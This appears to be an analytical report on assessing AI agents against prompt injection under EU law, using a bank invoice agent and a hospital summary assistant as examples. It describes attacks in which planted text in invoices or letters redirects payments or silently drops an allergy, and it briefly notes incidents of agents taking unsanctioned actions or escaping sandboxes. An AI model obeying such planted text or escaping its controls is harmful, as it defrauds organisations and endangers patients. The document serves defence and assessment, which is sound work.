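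OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, used an outside tester and published the result, so it has done everything that ETSI's baseline standard requires or recommends of a developer on testing. The manufacturer of a bank agent built on the model must also test its own system, but a short series of attacks devised by its staff would be enough. Both companies could satisfy ETSI's testing provisions even though the model has an 8.5% chance of failing within 15 attempts.

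A breach is easier to establish if one of Gray Swan's stored attacks, placed in an invoice, redirects a payment. The agent would then have failed to meet point (f) of Annex I to the Cyber Resilience Act by not protecting payment data from unauthorised manipulation. It would also have an exploitable vulnerability under point (a), unless another part of the product blocked the payment.

It is less certain that the manufacturer would "know" of the vulnerability. After the public competition, Gray Swan withheld most of the attack texts, gave each developer those that had worked on its own models, and offered to run the whole benchmark on request. A model's developer may therefore have an attack text that the agent's manufacturer has never seen, and the Act does not settle whether a supplier's knowledge counts as the manufacturer's. However, the manufacturer must exercise due diligence over components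 from other companies. Reading a public system card and requesting a benchmark run take little effort, so a manufacturer that did neither would have a weak excuse for not knowing.

An attack that works only some of the time may still count as a known vulnerability, though a manufacturer might argue otherwise. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, but at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models worked again. An assessor could reproduce such an attack in a few minutes, and a fraudster could resend the invoice if the first attempt failed.

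Suppose the manufacturer of a bank agent uses a model with the weakness measured in Claude Opus 4.6 and lets it operate suppliers' websites through a graphical interface. With safeguards on, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed in more than half of cases. The manufacturer could still have a risk assessment, a log of the agent's actions, a process for handling vulnerabilities and passing test results.

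The most promising objection is to the design, because point (j) requires manufacturers to limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces. If suppliers could deliver the same invoices as files, an authority could ask why the agent needs to look at whole web pages, with their advertisements and comments. ETSI's rule on permissions supports the same objection, since an agent that controls a logged-in browser can usually do more than download an invoice. The manufacturer could answer that many suppliers offer no other way to obtain invoices, but assessors could disagree about whether that justifies the risk.

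If a hospital assistant is a high-risk medical device, Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers a planted line that makes it leave an allergy out of a summary without saying so. One successful attack would not prove a breach, because the notified body would still have to judge whether the defences were appropriate to the risk.

The provider could point to the clinician who signs each note and to a log of everything the assistant did, but neither is a convincing defence if the attack conceals itself. The clinician sees only a plausible summary, and Dziemian and colleagues argue that such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect without prohibitive difficulty. ETSI's rule on technical support for human oversight is more specific than the AI Act. The provider could probably meet ETSI's rule by highlighting hidden text and displaying the allergies from the letter beside the draft, although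 an attack might still get through.

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke could also have satisfied the testing clauses, because a supplier using any of them could have fully documented the mostly good results from that defence's developers. An assessor would have to rely on general terms such as "withstand" to reject such evidence under ETSI's current wording.

### Reasons to expect less harm

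Newer models resist injection better. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attack success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and from 27.0% to 8.5% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 2,679 attacks they had collected, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. If improvements continue at this pace, a requirement based on today's rates could soon be too lenient.

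The size of the improvement is harder to judge. People developed these stored attacks against other, often weaker, models, and such attacks transfer poorly to resistant ones. For example, none of the attacks collected from the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A new attacker working directly on Opus 5 would probably succeed more often than the measured 2.0%. But every attack in the 2,679-text collection had already succeeded against some model, so the collection is much more dangerous than a random sample of what fraudsters send.

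Evidence from outside the benchmark also supports the improvement. OpenAI built a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access, and repeatedly revised it to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct injection, which is typed into a chat, and higher ones for indirect injection, which arrives through tools and outside content. An attacker would reach either example product by the indirect route.

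Test settings can also favour the attacker. Contestants in the public competition could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to make the agent take. A person sending a letter to a hospital normally has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against treating them as measures of security in real use. The bound does not cover attackers who adapt to the agent's replies over several turns.

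None of these measurements covers money stolen or patients harmed. Criminals may find ordinary methods, such as stolen passwords and forged letters, cheaper than attacking an agent, so a bank might reasonably spend more on those risks first. But a lack of recorded losses is weak evidence that attacks are rare, since an organisation could easily file a redirected payment as ordinary invoice fraud, or an allergy missing from a patient's record as a clinician's mistake. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties may lead to better records of attacks on the products it covers, if manufacturers recognise injections.

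The strongest reason for optimism is that most of the published rates do not include the effect of defences a manufacturer can build around the model, such as a rule that payments go only to approved accounts. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training is not enough, and recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

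## What an assessor can verify in a system's design

An assessor can assume that a prompt injection succeeds and check what the deceived language model could do next. The limits on the model come from program code, permissions and configuration, which the assessor can read. For example, a rule that the bank agent may pay only accounts in the supplier file limits the damage. Testing how often an attacker can deceive the model gives only an estimate, because the assessor can try only a sample of attacks.

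A product can be good at resisting prompt injection but bad at limiting the damage from a successful attack, or the reverse. A very resistant model with unrestricted access to payments will rarely fail, but one failure could be expensive. A model that attackers deceive every day may do little damage if the rest of the product gives it access to little data and few actions.

### The comparison with SQL injection

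The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued for this approach in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The NCSC had noticed that many security professionals assume the two attacks are alike and so expect a similar remedy.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the user's data, but a language model has no such separation. David C describes markers, training and attack detection as attempts to impose one, and concludes that developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly.

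He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but developers of AI products should expect the confusion to recur and should reduce its likelihood and impact. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

One objection to this argument is that a system can be secure even if its model is not. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, agree that inherently robust models are extremely hard to build, but believe careful design can protect the system as a whole. One of their designs restores something like a parameterised query. A model writes commands containing named placeholders, and ordinary software fills them with untrusted text that this model never sees. The separation fails only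 when some model has to read the text to do the job. David C cites their paper as a source of suitable designs, so the disagreement is mostly one of emphasis.

His conclusion is also a prediction, which he hedges with "may" and "a good chance". Training could eventually make successful attacks so rare that the missing separation hardly matters, but an assessor cannot certify a product based on that possibility.

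### Later guidance from the NCSC and its partners

In May 2026, the NCSC and five agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* as joint guidance. One of its scenarios involves an agent much like the bank's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the agent acted under its own identity.

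The agencies recommend minimal permissions, authorisation checks on every request, and explicit control flows that limit the agent to authorised actions. They also recommend injection filters as one of several layers of defence. Their strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out payments and medication orders.

They are sceptical of current evaluation methods, which can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They think this makes "reliable validation of agent security and system architectures nearly impossible". This is a serious criticism of tests that run an agent through scenarios, but it applies less to a claim such as "this agent holds no credential for releasing payments", which an assessor can check without running the model.

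The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the advice tells organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards or on prompting. It also tells them to always run agents in sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what software can reach, and to deny network access by default where possible. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports a further warning that agents may find weaknesses in the controls and escape the sandbox. Because design-based limits are software too, an assessor has to look for ordinary bugs in them.

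### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an operator gives the agent only the permissions its task requires. David C endorses a stricter version from an online discussion, in which a model processing someone's text should have its privileges reduced to that person's. For example, a supplier may send the bank an invoice but may not edit the supplier file, so a model reading the invoice should not be able to edit the file either.

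To check this, an assessor lists the agent's tools and credentials, looks up what each credential allows in the bank's systems, and attempts some forbidden actions. The result holds whatever the model outputs, provided that the payment system enforces its own permissions and the agent has no other way to perform those actions, such as a password it shares with staff.

However, an attack may need only the permissions that the task requires. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send e-mail, which an attacker can use to leak confidential data in a plausible message.

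*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured a related defence, in which a model picks the tools for each task at the start and the system disables the rest. The tests used *AgentDojo*'s simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o and one fixed style of attack. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. Ten of those 20 were in the banking tasks, where the attacker can want the same tool that the user needs, such as the one for making payments. A permission list written by the operator would not depend on a model's choice, but it would still leave the attacker any tool that the user needs.

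### Plans made before reading untrusted text

An agent can also decide on all its actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The model plans two steps, reading the calendar and sending an e-mail to the boss's address, and a program then carries them out. An instruction planted in a calendar entry cannot add a recipient or a third step, but it can change the body of the e-mail.

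An assessor can confirm from the code that planning ends before outside text arrives, and that the program blocks any action that is not in the plan. The guarantee assumes that the user's own request contains no malicious instructions, so it fails if the user pastes in text from an attacker's website.

Design restrictions meant to prevent prompt injection can make an agent less able to complete tasks in which the next step depends on what a document says. Costa and colleagues tested an agent whose planning model never sees the contents of tool results. No injections succeeded, but the agent completed only 57.4% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary agent. It finished some of its tasks only by guessing the information it could not see.

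### A separate model for untrusted text

Many tasks need a model to read untrusted text at some point. The programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the actions. It never sees untrusted text.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted document and answers questions about it. It has no tools.
3. An ordinary program stores each answer under a name, such as "account number 1", and shows the privileged model only the name.
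4. When the privileged model uses that name in an action, the program inserts the stored value.

The assessor can check that the quarantined model has no tools and that its answers never enter the privileged model's text. Injected instructions then cannot reach the model that chooses the actions, but they can still corrupt the quarantined model's answers. If that model extracts an account number from a doctored invoice, the program will insert the fraudster's number into a payment the user requested. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes this as the gap that isolation alone leaves open.

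Developers can limit the effect of a prompt injection by restricting the form of a model's answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices and e-mails them to the accounts department. A separate model examines each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then at most get itself e-mailed as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending a real one.

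### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, closes the gap by recording where every value came from. According to *CaMeLoT*, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call. A bank could set the policy to deny any payment whose account number did not come from the supplier file.

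Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, applies the same idea to an agent that plans as it goes. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read every source may read the result. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model. If the model opens that text, everything it produces afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks sensitive actions. A quarantined model can answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text, and the policy may let that answer influence an action, because one bit is too small to carry an instruction.

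Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can stop secret data from flowing directly to places an attacker can observe. The attacker might still infer something about the data from which actions the agent takes. The guarantee also holds only if the user's request, the configuration and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and the labels are correct. If the bank labelled its supplier file as trusted but let the agent write to it, a fraudster could use one invoice to put a false account number in the file and the next to have the agent pay that account.

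With policy checks switched on, no injection succeeded against any agent in Microsoft's tests. The team labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, which weakens this evidence because a developer who had not seen the attacks might not have labelled the data correctly. The result also depends on the team's decision to discount, after inspection, three successes that the automatic scoring recorded against FIDES.

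The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

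Except in travel, FIDES completes more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of policy, but in banking it still loses almost half the tasks that the unprotected agent could complete. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the policy is meant to prevent. A better model can't complete tasks that the policy forbids, but it can recover some of the other losses. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES with policy checks completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

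A policy also cannot guarantee that a permitted action is sensible. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts but not the hidden descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as a success.

It is also hard for an assessor to prove in advance how a CaMeL plan will behave. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse before they run. The policy that checks each tool call is better to examine, since it can be much shorter and does not change from task to task.

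### Human approval

An assessor can verify that only an employee's credentials can release a payment, and can check which details the approval screen displays. The assessor should also check who decides when the agent needs approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, must make that decision. Otherwise an attacker could try to persuade the agent that a payment was too routine to need approval.

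Beurer-Kellner and colleagues share the OCC's concern about overloaded reviewers, but suggest that tracking the flow of data could make human review more effective. For instance, the bank's approval screen might show that an account number came from an invoice and differs from the one on file. An assessor can confirm from the code that the warning appears, but would need trials to find out how often staff act on it.

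### Claims about the bank agent

Suppose the manufacturer claims that no text in an invoice can change the account to which the bank pays a given supplier. An assessor could settle this in four steps:

1. Find every place in the code that can create or edit a payment.
2. Trace the account number in each of them back to its source. The claim fails if any number comes from the invoice or from the model's output.
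3. Check that neither the agent nor any tool it can call has permission to change the supplier file.
4. Replace the language model with a short program that always requests payment to an attacker's account, and confirm that the rest of the product refuses.

The fourth step simulates a completely deceived model, so the assessor does not need hundreds of differently worded invoices. The refusal comes from ordinary code that returns the same result each time. The conclusion is as reliable as any careful software review, but it could still be wrong if the assessor missed a route or a bug.

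Other claims about the same product need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice text cannot change a supplier's account number | Code and permissions | Yes or no |
| The agent cannot release a payment | Credentials | Yes or no |
| No draft payment exceeds the matching purchase order | Code, if a program compares the two | Yes or no |
| The agent matches each invoice to the right supplier | Tests, unless a program matches them by registration number | Success rate |
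| The agent reads the amount correctly when there is no purchase order | Tests | Success rate |
| Employees notice fraudulent drafts | Trials with staff | Success rate |

The statistical claims matter because a fraudster may already be an approved supplier. Planted text could make the model match another supplier's invoice to the fraudster's entry in the supplier file, and the payment would then go to the fraudster's approved account. The assessor has to rely on attack success rates and their upper bounds to evaluate these claims.

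The design also moves some of the risk to updates of the file, which somebody has to make when a supplier changes banks. If an employee made the change relying on the agent's summary of a letter, the fraud would still succeed. The assessor therefore has to check that updates go through a separate procedure, such as a phone call to a known number.

The bank loses little from these limits, mainly the automatic handling of new suppliers and changed accounts. Every invoice requires the same few steps, so the agent never needs to follow instructions in a file, unlike an agent doing many of Microsoft's banking tasks.

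### The hospital assistant

The hospital assistant is a harder case because its task is to act on what the letter says. An assessor can still verify whether the assistant is able to send data out of the hospital, sign its own drafts or open another patient's record. The assessor can also check whether a program lets letters add allergies to the record but not remove them, and whether a separate model reads each document. If so, a planted line in one letter cannot affect what the assistant extracts from another.

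None of this protects information about an allergy that appears only in the doctored letter. A policy that kept all untrusted text out of the record would stop the attack, but it would also stop the assistant from recording anything from the letter. If the quarantined model can only answer yes or no, its answers carry too little information to hijack an agent, but the attack still succeeds if the model answers wrongly when asked whether the letter mentions a penicillin allergy.

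Microsoft's count of zero successful injections therefore has little bearing on this product. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an e-mail could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. Their count left out attacks that changed text without changing the agent's actions or leaking confidential data. That is often reasonable for a bank, but the hospital's product exists to produce text.

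The relevant attacker is someone who can add a line to a letter that another person wrote, because a doctor who writes the whole letter could leave out the allergy without any injection. The hospital could make this attack harder by accepting letters only through authenticated channels, and an assessor can verify that it does. But an injected line could still arrive through such a channel if the doctor's computer is compromised or the doctor pastes in text from elsewhere.

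A better remedy, where possible, is to have an ordinary program handle the critical facts instead of the model. If referral letters listed allergies in a fixed field, a program could copy that field into the draft, and no text elsewhere in the letter could alter it. This is close to a parameterised query. It doesn't work for letters that are scanned or mention the allergy only in passing. For those, the assessor has to measure how often the assistant omits an allergy, with and without planted text, and the hospital has to decide whether it can tolerate the omission rates. On David C's advice, a hospital that cannot tolerate them should not use a language model for this task.

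### The assessment of FIOR's agent gateway

A published assessment from November 2026 shows how an outside body can judge a product one claim at a time. FIOR, a British company, sells a gateway that sits between AI agents and a company's systems. It gives each agent a cryptographic identity, checks every attempted action against rules on matters such as scope, rate and time, and blocks any action the rules do not allow. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that the security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims about the gateway under an NCSC method called Principles Based Assurance.

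The supplier provides evidence for each claim, and the assessors grade the claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. NCC Group found no claims unmet or resting on an assumption, but it doubted one because FIOR had not shown that people with disabilities could securely install, use and maintain the product. A buyer learns more from these grades than from a single overall pass, because the grades show where the evidence fell short.

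The claims cover secure development, distribution, vulnerability handling, support, usability, data protection and logging. They concern whether the gateway can protect itself from common attacks. According to Biometric Update, the process does not test whether every advertised security function works or whether the product stops every kind of malicious agent behaviour. The result is not a certification, and it covers only version 26.2.

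The assessment therefore does not show that an agent behind the gateway is safe from prompt injection. If the bank agent has permission to prepare payments and is tricked by a false account number in an invoice, the gateway still registers a known agent performing a permitted action. It would block the payment only if the bank had written a rule about payees, and NCC Group did not assess any bank's rules.

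FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's premises, but the assessors documented outbound connections to a system that FIOR hosts, without specifying what data they carry. A bank that read only the count of 72 claims would not know to ask about these connections.

An assessor could use the same method to answer the bank's main question if the claims included "no invoice text can change a supplier's account number". Someone has to add that claim, and an AI vendor has little reason to volunteer one that its product might not meet.

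## How long an assessment result holds

A test result or certificate reflects one version of a product and the attacks known at the time, so it can go out of date when someone changes the product or attackers find better methods. EU law requires a new assessment after some product changes, but for new attacks it relies mainly on the manufacturer to keep testing.

### When a change requires a new assessment

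Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change made after sale is a substantial modification if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, or alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered. According to the recitals, this applies to changes the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, such as a software update that increases the level of risk.

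A substantially modified product counts as a new product and needs a new conformity assessment. The manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's guidance. The bank agent's manufacturer may use internal control, so it decides both whether a change is substantial and whether the changed agent complies.

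The AI Act defines substantial changes to high-risk systems similarly. CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, analyses the definition in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. They must also stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

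Providers can therefore avoid some reassessments by defining the initial assessment broadly, as CERRE points out. A broad definition could make the planning requirement almost meaningless for prompt injection. A provider that writes "we may replace the language model" has foreseen the replacement, but not how the new model will respond to planted instructions. A more useful plan would name the tests a new model must pass and the highest attack success rate the provider will accept.

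### Four changes to the bank agent

A security patch normally needs no new assessment. If an update reduces risk and leaves the intended purpose unchanged, the European Union does not consider it a substantial modification, even if it changes some functions. When the manufacturer fixes a bug in the program that opens invoices, earlier injection results probably still hold. They are less reliable if the patch retrains a filter that looks for planted instructions, because the new filter may catch a recent attack but miss an old one. The manufacturer would have to rerun the old attacks to notice this.

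The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before each request. A manufacturer can rewrite it without touching any program code, but *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), from the security-testing firm SCHUTZWERK, explains that whether a change is substantial depends on its effect, not on its version number or the amount of code. An instruction to accept new account numbers from invoices would probably be substantial, while a politer tone would not. A rewording meant to stop the agent asking so many questions is harder to classify. It could raise the attack success rate, because the agent would also question fewer doctored invoices.

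If the system prompt is stored on the manufacturer's server, the manufacturer can change it without the bank installing anything, so the bank may never learn of the change. If customers can edit the prompt, they may do so without the manufacturer knowing. Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modified a high-risk assistant would become its provider and would need a new conformity assessment. But under the Cyber Resilience Act, a customer takes on the manufacturer's duties only if it also makes the modified product available on the market, which a bank editing its own copy does not do.

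A new tool connection is more likely to be a substantial modification. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the criteria in the European Commission's guidance include whether an update adds interfaces, communication channels or external dependencies, or makes new attack scenarios possible. If the bank agent gained access to e-mail, anyone who could e-mail the bank could try to inject text. The guidance also gives the example of a system that displays data from machines and later gains the ability to control them, which changes its purpose. The bank agent would change similarly if it began to release payments as well as prepare them. The manufacturer may not know about connections that the bank's staff add.

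Replacing the underlying model is the hardest case. CERRE considers a vendor that moves a recruitment tool to a newer general-purpose model, and concludes that the need for a new assessment depends partly on whether the initial one anticipated the change. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it also depends on whether the risk has increased. Newer models are often more resistant to injection, but they can also be more likely to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, as Anthropic has warned about Claude Opus 5.5. The manufacturer can find out whether the risk has increased only by repeating the injection tests, so it has to do much of the work of a new assessment before it knows whether the law requires one.

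The legal position is even less clear if another company develops and runs the model. The model may fall outside the legal definition of the product, and replacing it may not count as a change to the product. The manufacturer would still have to exercise due diligence over the model and keep its own risk assessment up to date. To do so, it has to know when the model is replaced, so it should insist on a contract that fixes the model version or requires advance notice of a replacement.

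| Change | Substantial modification? | Who can notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Usually not | Manufacturer |
| New system prompt | If it adds unforeseen risk or changes the purpose | Manufacturer or bank, whichever edits it |
| New tool connection | Often, unless the manufacturer foresaw and assessed it | Manufacturer or bank, whichever adds it |
| Replacement model | Depends on the risk, the original plan and who runs the model | Model's developer, or the manufacturer if it chooses the new model |

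Some of the old evidence remains valid after the manufacturer replaces the model. If an assessor substituted for the model a program that always requested payment to an attacker's account, and the rest of the product blocked the payment, that result holds whichever model the agent uses. The manufacturer has to measure the attack success rate again because it depends on the model.

Products sold before 11 December 2027 get more lenient treatment. *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), from the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that lobbied on the guidance, reports that if these products are substantially modified, only the modified part must comply. If a bank agent sold before that date gained an e-mail connection in 2028, its manufacturer might assess the connection but not the older model that reads the messages. That would be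 a poor assessment of prompt injection, because the danger comes from combining the two.

A change to a neighbouring system can also make a result out of date. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system's risk scores feed into others. The provider recalibrates that system under a plan declared in advance, which is probably not a substantial modification, but the systems that use its scores may become less accurate. The hospital assistant could have a similar problem. Suppose the hospital's scanning program reads an image of each letter and so misses white text on a white page. If the hospital switches to a program that extracts the file's stored text, hidden instructions will start to reach the assistant. Only the hospital can notice this, and its staff may not realise that the old program kept such instructions out.

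### The argument of *Certifying Ghosts*

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that a certificate can lose its meaning even if nobody changes the product. According to the paper, the Cyber Resilience Act relies on four unstated premises:

1. Finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill.
2. A manufacturer can know which vulnerabilities are exploitable when it puts the product on the market.
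3. Exploitation is rare and distinct enough to detect.
4. Manufacturers can fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

Mayoral-Vilches thinks automated attack tools undermine all four. The Act can handle a larger number of discovered flaws, because it lets manufacturers prioritise the most serious ones. It works less well when a flaw that nobody knew about during the assessment becomes easy to find a week later. An attacker can now break in, but the product is unchanged, so there is no substantial modification that would require a new assessment.

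The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their descriptions, but only 7% without them. In a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in 54 million lines of code, at about $152 per task. In another dataset, the median time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025.

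The trend is worrying, but the most recent figures may exaggerate it. If the dataset groups vulnerabilities by year of disclosure, its 2025 figures do not yet include the ones that attackers will take years to exploit. Much of the fall also came before capable AI agents existed, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges.

The proposed remedy is for an AI agent to attack the product continuously and feed its findings into rapid repairs, under human supervision. The certificate would then confirm that the product is continuously defended. In tests on two robots, a defensive system with such an agent reduced the share of attack objectives achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which stands to gain if regulators adopt the remedy because it relies on the company's tools. That is a good reason to test the remedy independently,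 but it does not refute the diagnosis.

The paper also overstates its case in claiming that the Act has no mechanism to account for attackers' growing abilities. The Act provides one by requiring the notified body to follow the state of the art after an EU-type examination, although this doesn't help buyers of the bank agent if its manufacturer uses internal control.

### How far the argument applies to prompt injection

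*Certifying Ghosts* is about AI as the attacker and explicitly excludes attacks on AI products, such as prompt injection, but its argument about certificates also applies well to measured attack success rates. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked excellent in earlier tests. The bank agent's good result could likewise become obsolete the day after its supplier receives a certificate.

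Finding injection attacks also takes less specialised skill than finding flaws in program code. Participants in Gray Swan's public competition only had to write persuasive text, and automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red can now do much of that work.

Susceptibility to prompt injection is harder to repair than an ordinary software bug, because a patch can remove the bug but no update fully removes the susceptibility. But a manufacturer that controls a remotely hosted model can improve it for every customer at once, without waiting for banks to install anything.

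The argument is much weaker for limits built into the product's design, such as a payment program that accepts only accounts in the supplier file, because they don't depend on how well attackers can deceive the model. The program may still contain an ordinary bug, and automated tools are getting better at finding those. An assessor should therefore state what could invalidate each finding. A new injection technique can make an attack success rate obsolete, while a finding about the payment program holds until someone changes the program or its permissions, or finds a flaw in it.

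### Duties that continue after sale

The Cyber Resilience Act addresses new attacks mainly by requiring manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period. The minimum period is five years, or the product's expected working life if that is shorter. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance requires manufacturers to test at intervals, more often for riskier products, and to review whether new threats call for different tests. A manufacturer that only gave the bank agent the same 50 malicious invoices every quarter would not meet this standard, but under internal control, outsiders might not notice.

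The agent could go through several language models in five years. The manufacturer may limit security updates to the latest version if customers can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for adapting their systems. SCHUTZWERK notes that ordinary testing and configuration do not count as extra costs. A bank may therefore have to leave the version it tested to keep receiving fixes, and it has to pay for its own retest when it upgrades.

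Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still complies. This could reveal a gradual fall in accuracy, but a successful injection may leave nothing unusual in the data. To find such attacks, the hospital assistant's provider would have to compare a sample of summaries with the original letters, including any hidden text, and would need the hospital's cooperation to get them.

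The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have been in force since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers send each report through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, according to Mondaq. A bank could therefore learn that its own test result is out of date because of an attack on another bank. Fines for failing to report begin only on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must keep reporting after the support period ends, when they no longer have to fix the product.

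### Whether a successful injection must be reported

The Act requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Suppose a fraudster's invoice makes the bank agent change an account number, and an employee releases the payment. The Act does not mention prompt injection, but on a plain reading the manufacturer must report this case once it has the evidence, because the fraudster exploited a weakness in the agent.

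A researcher's demonstration would not by itself trigger the Act's duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. SCHUTZWERK reports that the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, does not consider a vulnerability actively exploited merely because someone has published a way to exploit it. The thousands of successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition therefore created no reporting duty by themselves, but a manufacturer that knew one of them worked on its product would have to address it under the Act's other requirements.

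The duty to report is less clear when an attack only partly succeeds. If the payment program rejects the fraudster's account, the model's weakness was not exploitable in that way, and the manufacturer can report the attempt voluntarily. If the program accepts the account but an employee notices it in the draft, the attacker has still manipulated payment data. The manufacturer could argue that human review is part of the product's intended use and that it worked. Reporting would be safer, because an employee at another bank might miss the same change.

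A manufacturer might also object that the weakness belongs to another company's model. For third-party components, SCHUTZWERK asks whether the product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach it there, and whether anyone is exploiting it there. A model that runs remotely may not count as part of the product. But the bank agent also has its own weakness, because it acts on the model's output without checking the account number.

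The reporting deadlines start when an initial assessment establishes with reasonable certainty that exploitation has occurred. Establishing that may take a long time or never happen. The agent could have paid the wrong account through an ordinary error, and the manufacturer would need the original invoice and the bank's logs to tell whether this was an error or an attack. Mayoral-Vilches predicts that the reporting rule will produce either too many reports or too few. For prompt injection, too few seems more likely, because victims may not recognise the attack.

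The Act also leaves open whether a reworded attack exploits the same vulnerability. If the vulnerability is the agent's general tendency to follow planted instructions, the manufacturer may already have reported it. If each effective wording is a separate vulnerability, the manufacturer could have to keep filing new reports. A mitigating measure, such as a better filter, would start the 14-day deadline for the final report even if a complete fix never becomes available.

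### Expiry dates, retests and continuous testing

A fixed expiry date is the cheapest way to limit how long buyers rely on an old result. Medical device certificates, for example, currently last up to five years. The manufacturer pays for one full assessment per period, even if little has changed. But a certificate can remain valid long after a new attack technique has defeated the product.

Periodic retests shorten this delay, but each one takes testers' time. If a new technique is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, the average wait until the next test is half the interval. The figures below assume the next test includes the new technique.

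| Approach | Average wait for the next test | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year expiry | 2.5 years | A full assessment every five years | Changes and attacks during the five years |
| Yearly retest | 6 months | Skilled testers once a year | Changes and attacks between tests |
| Quarterly retest, as under AIUC-1 | About 6 weeks | Skilled testers four times a year | Short-lived changes, and attacks the testers don't try |
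| Continuous testing | Little or none | Computing, and staff to investigate results | Techniques the automated attacker lacks |

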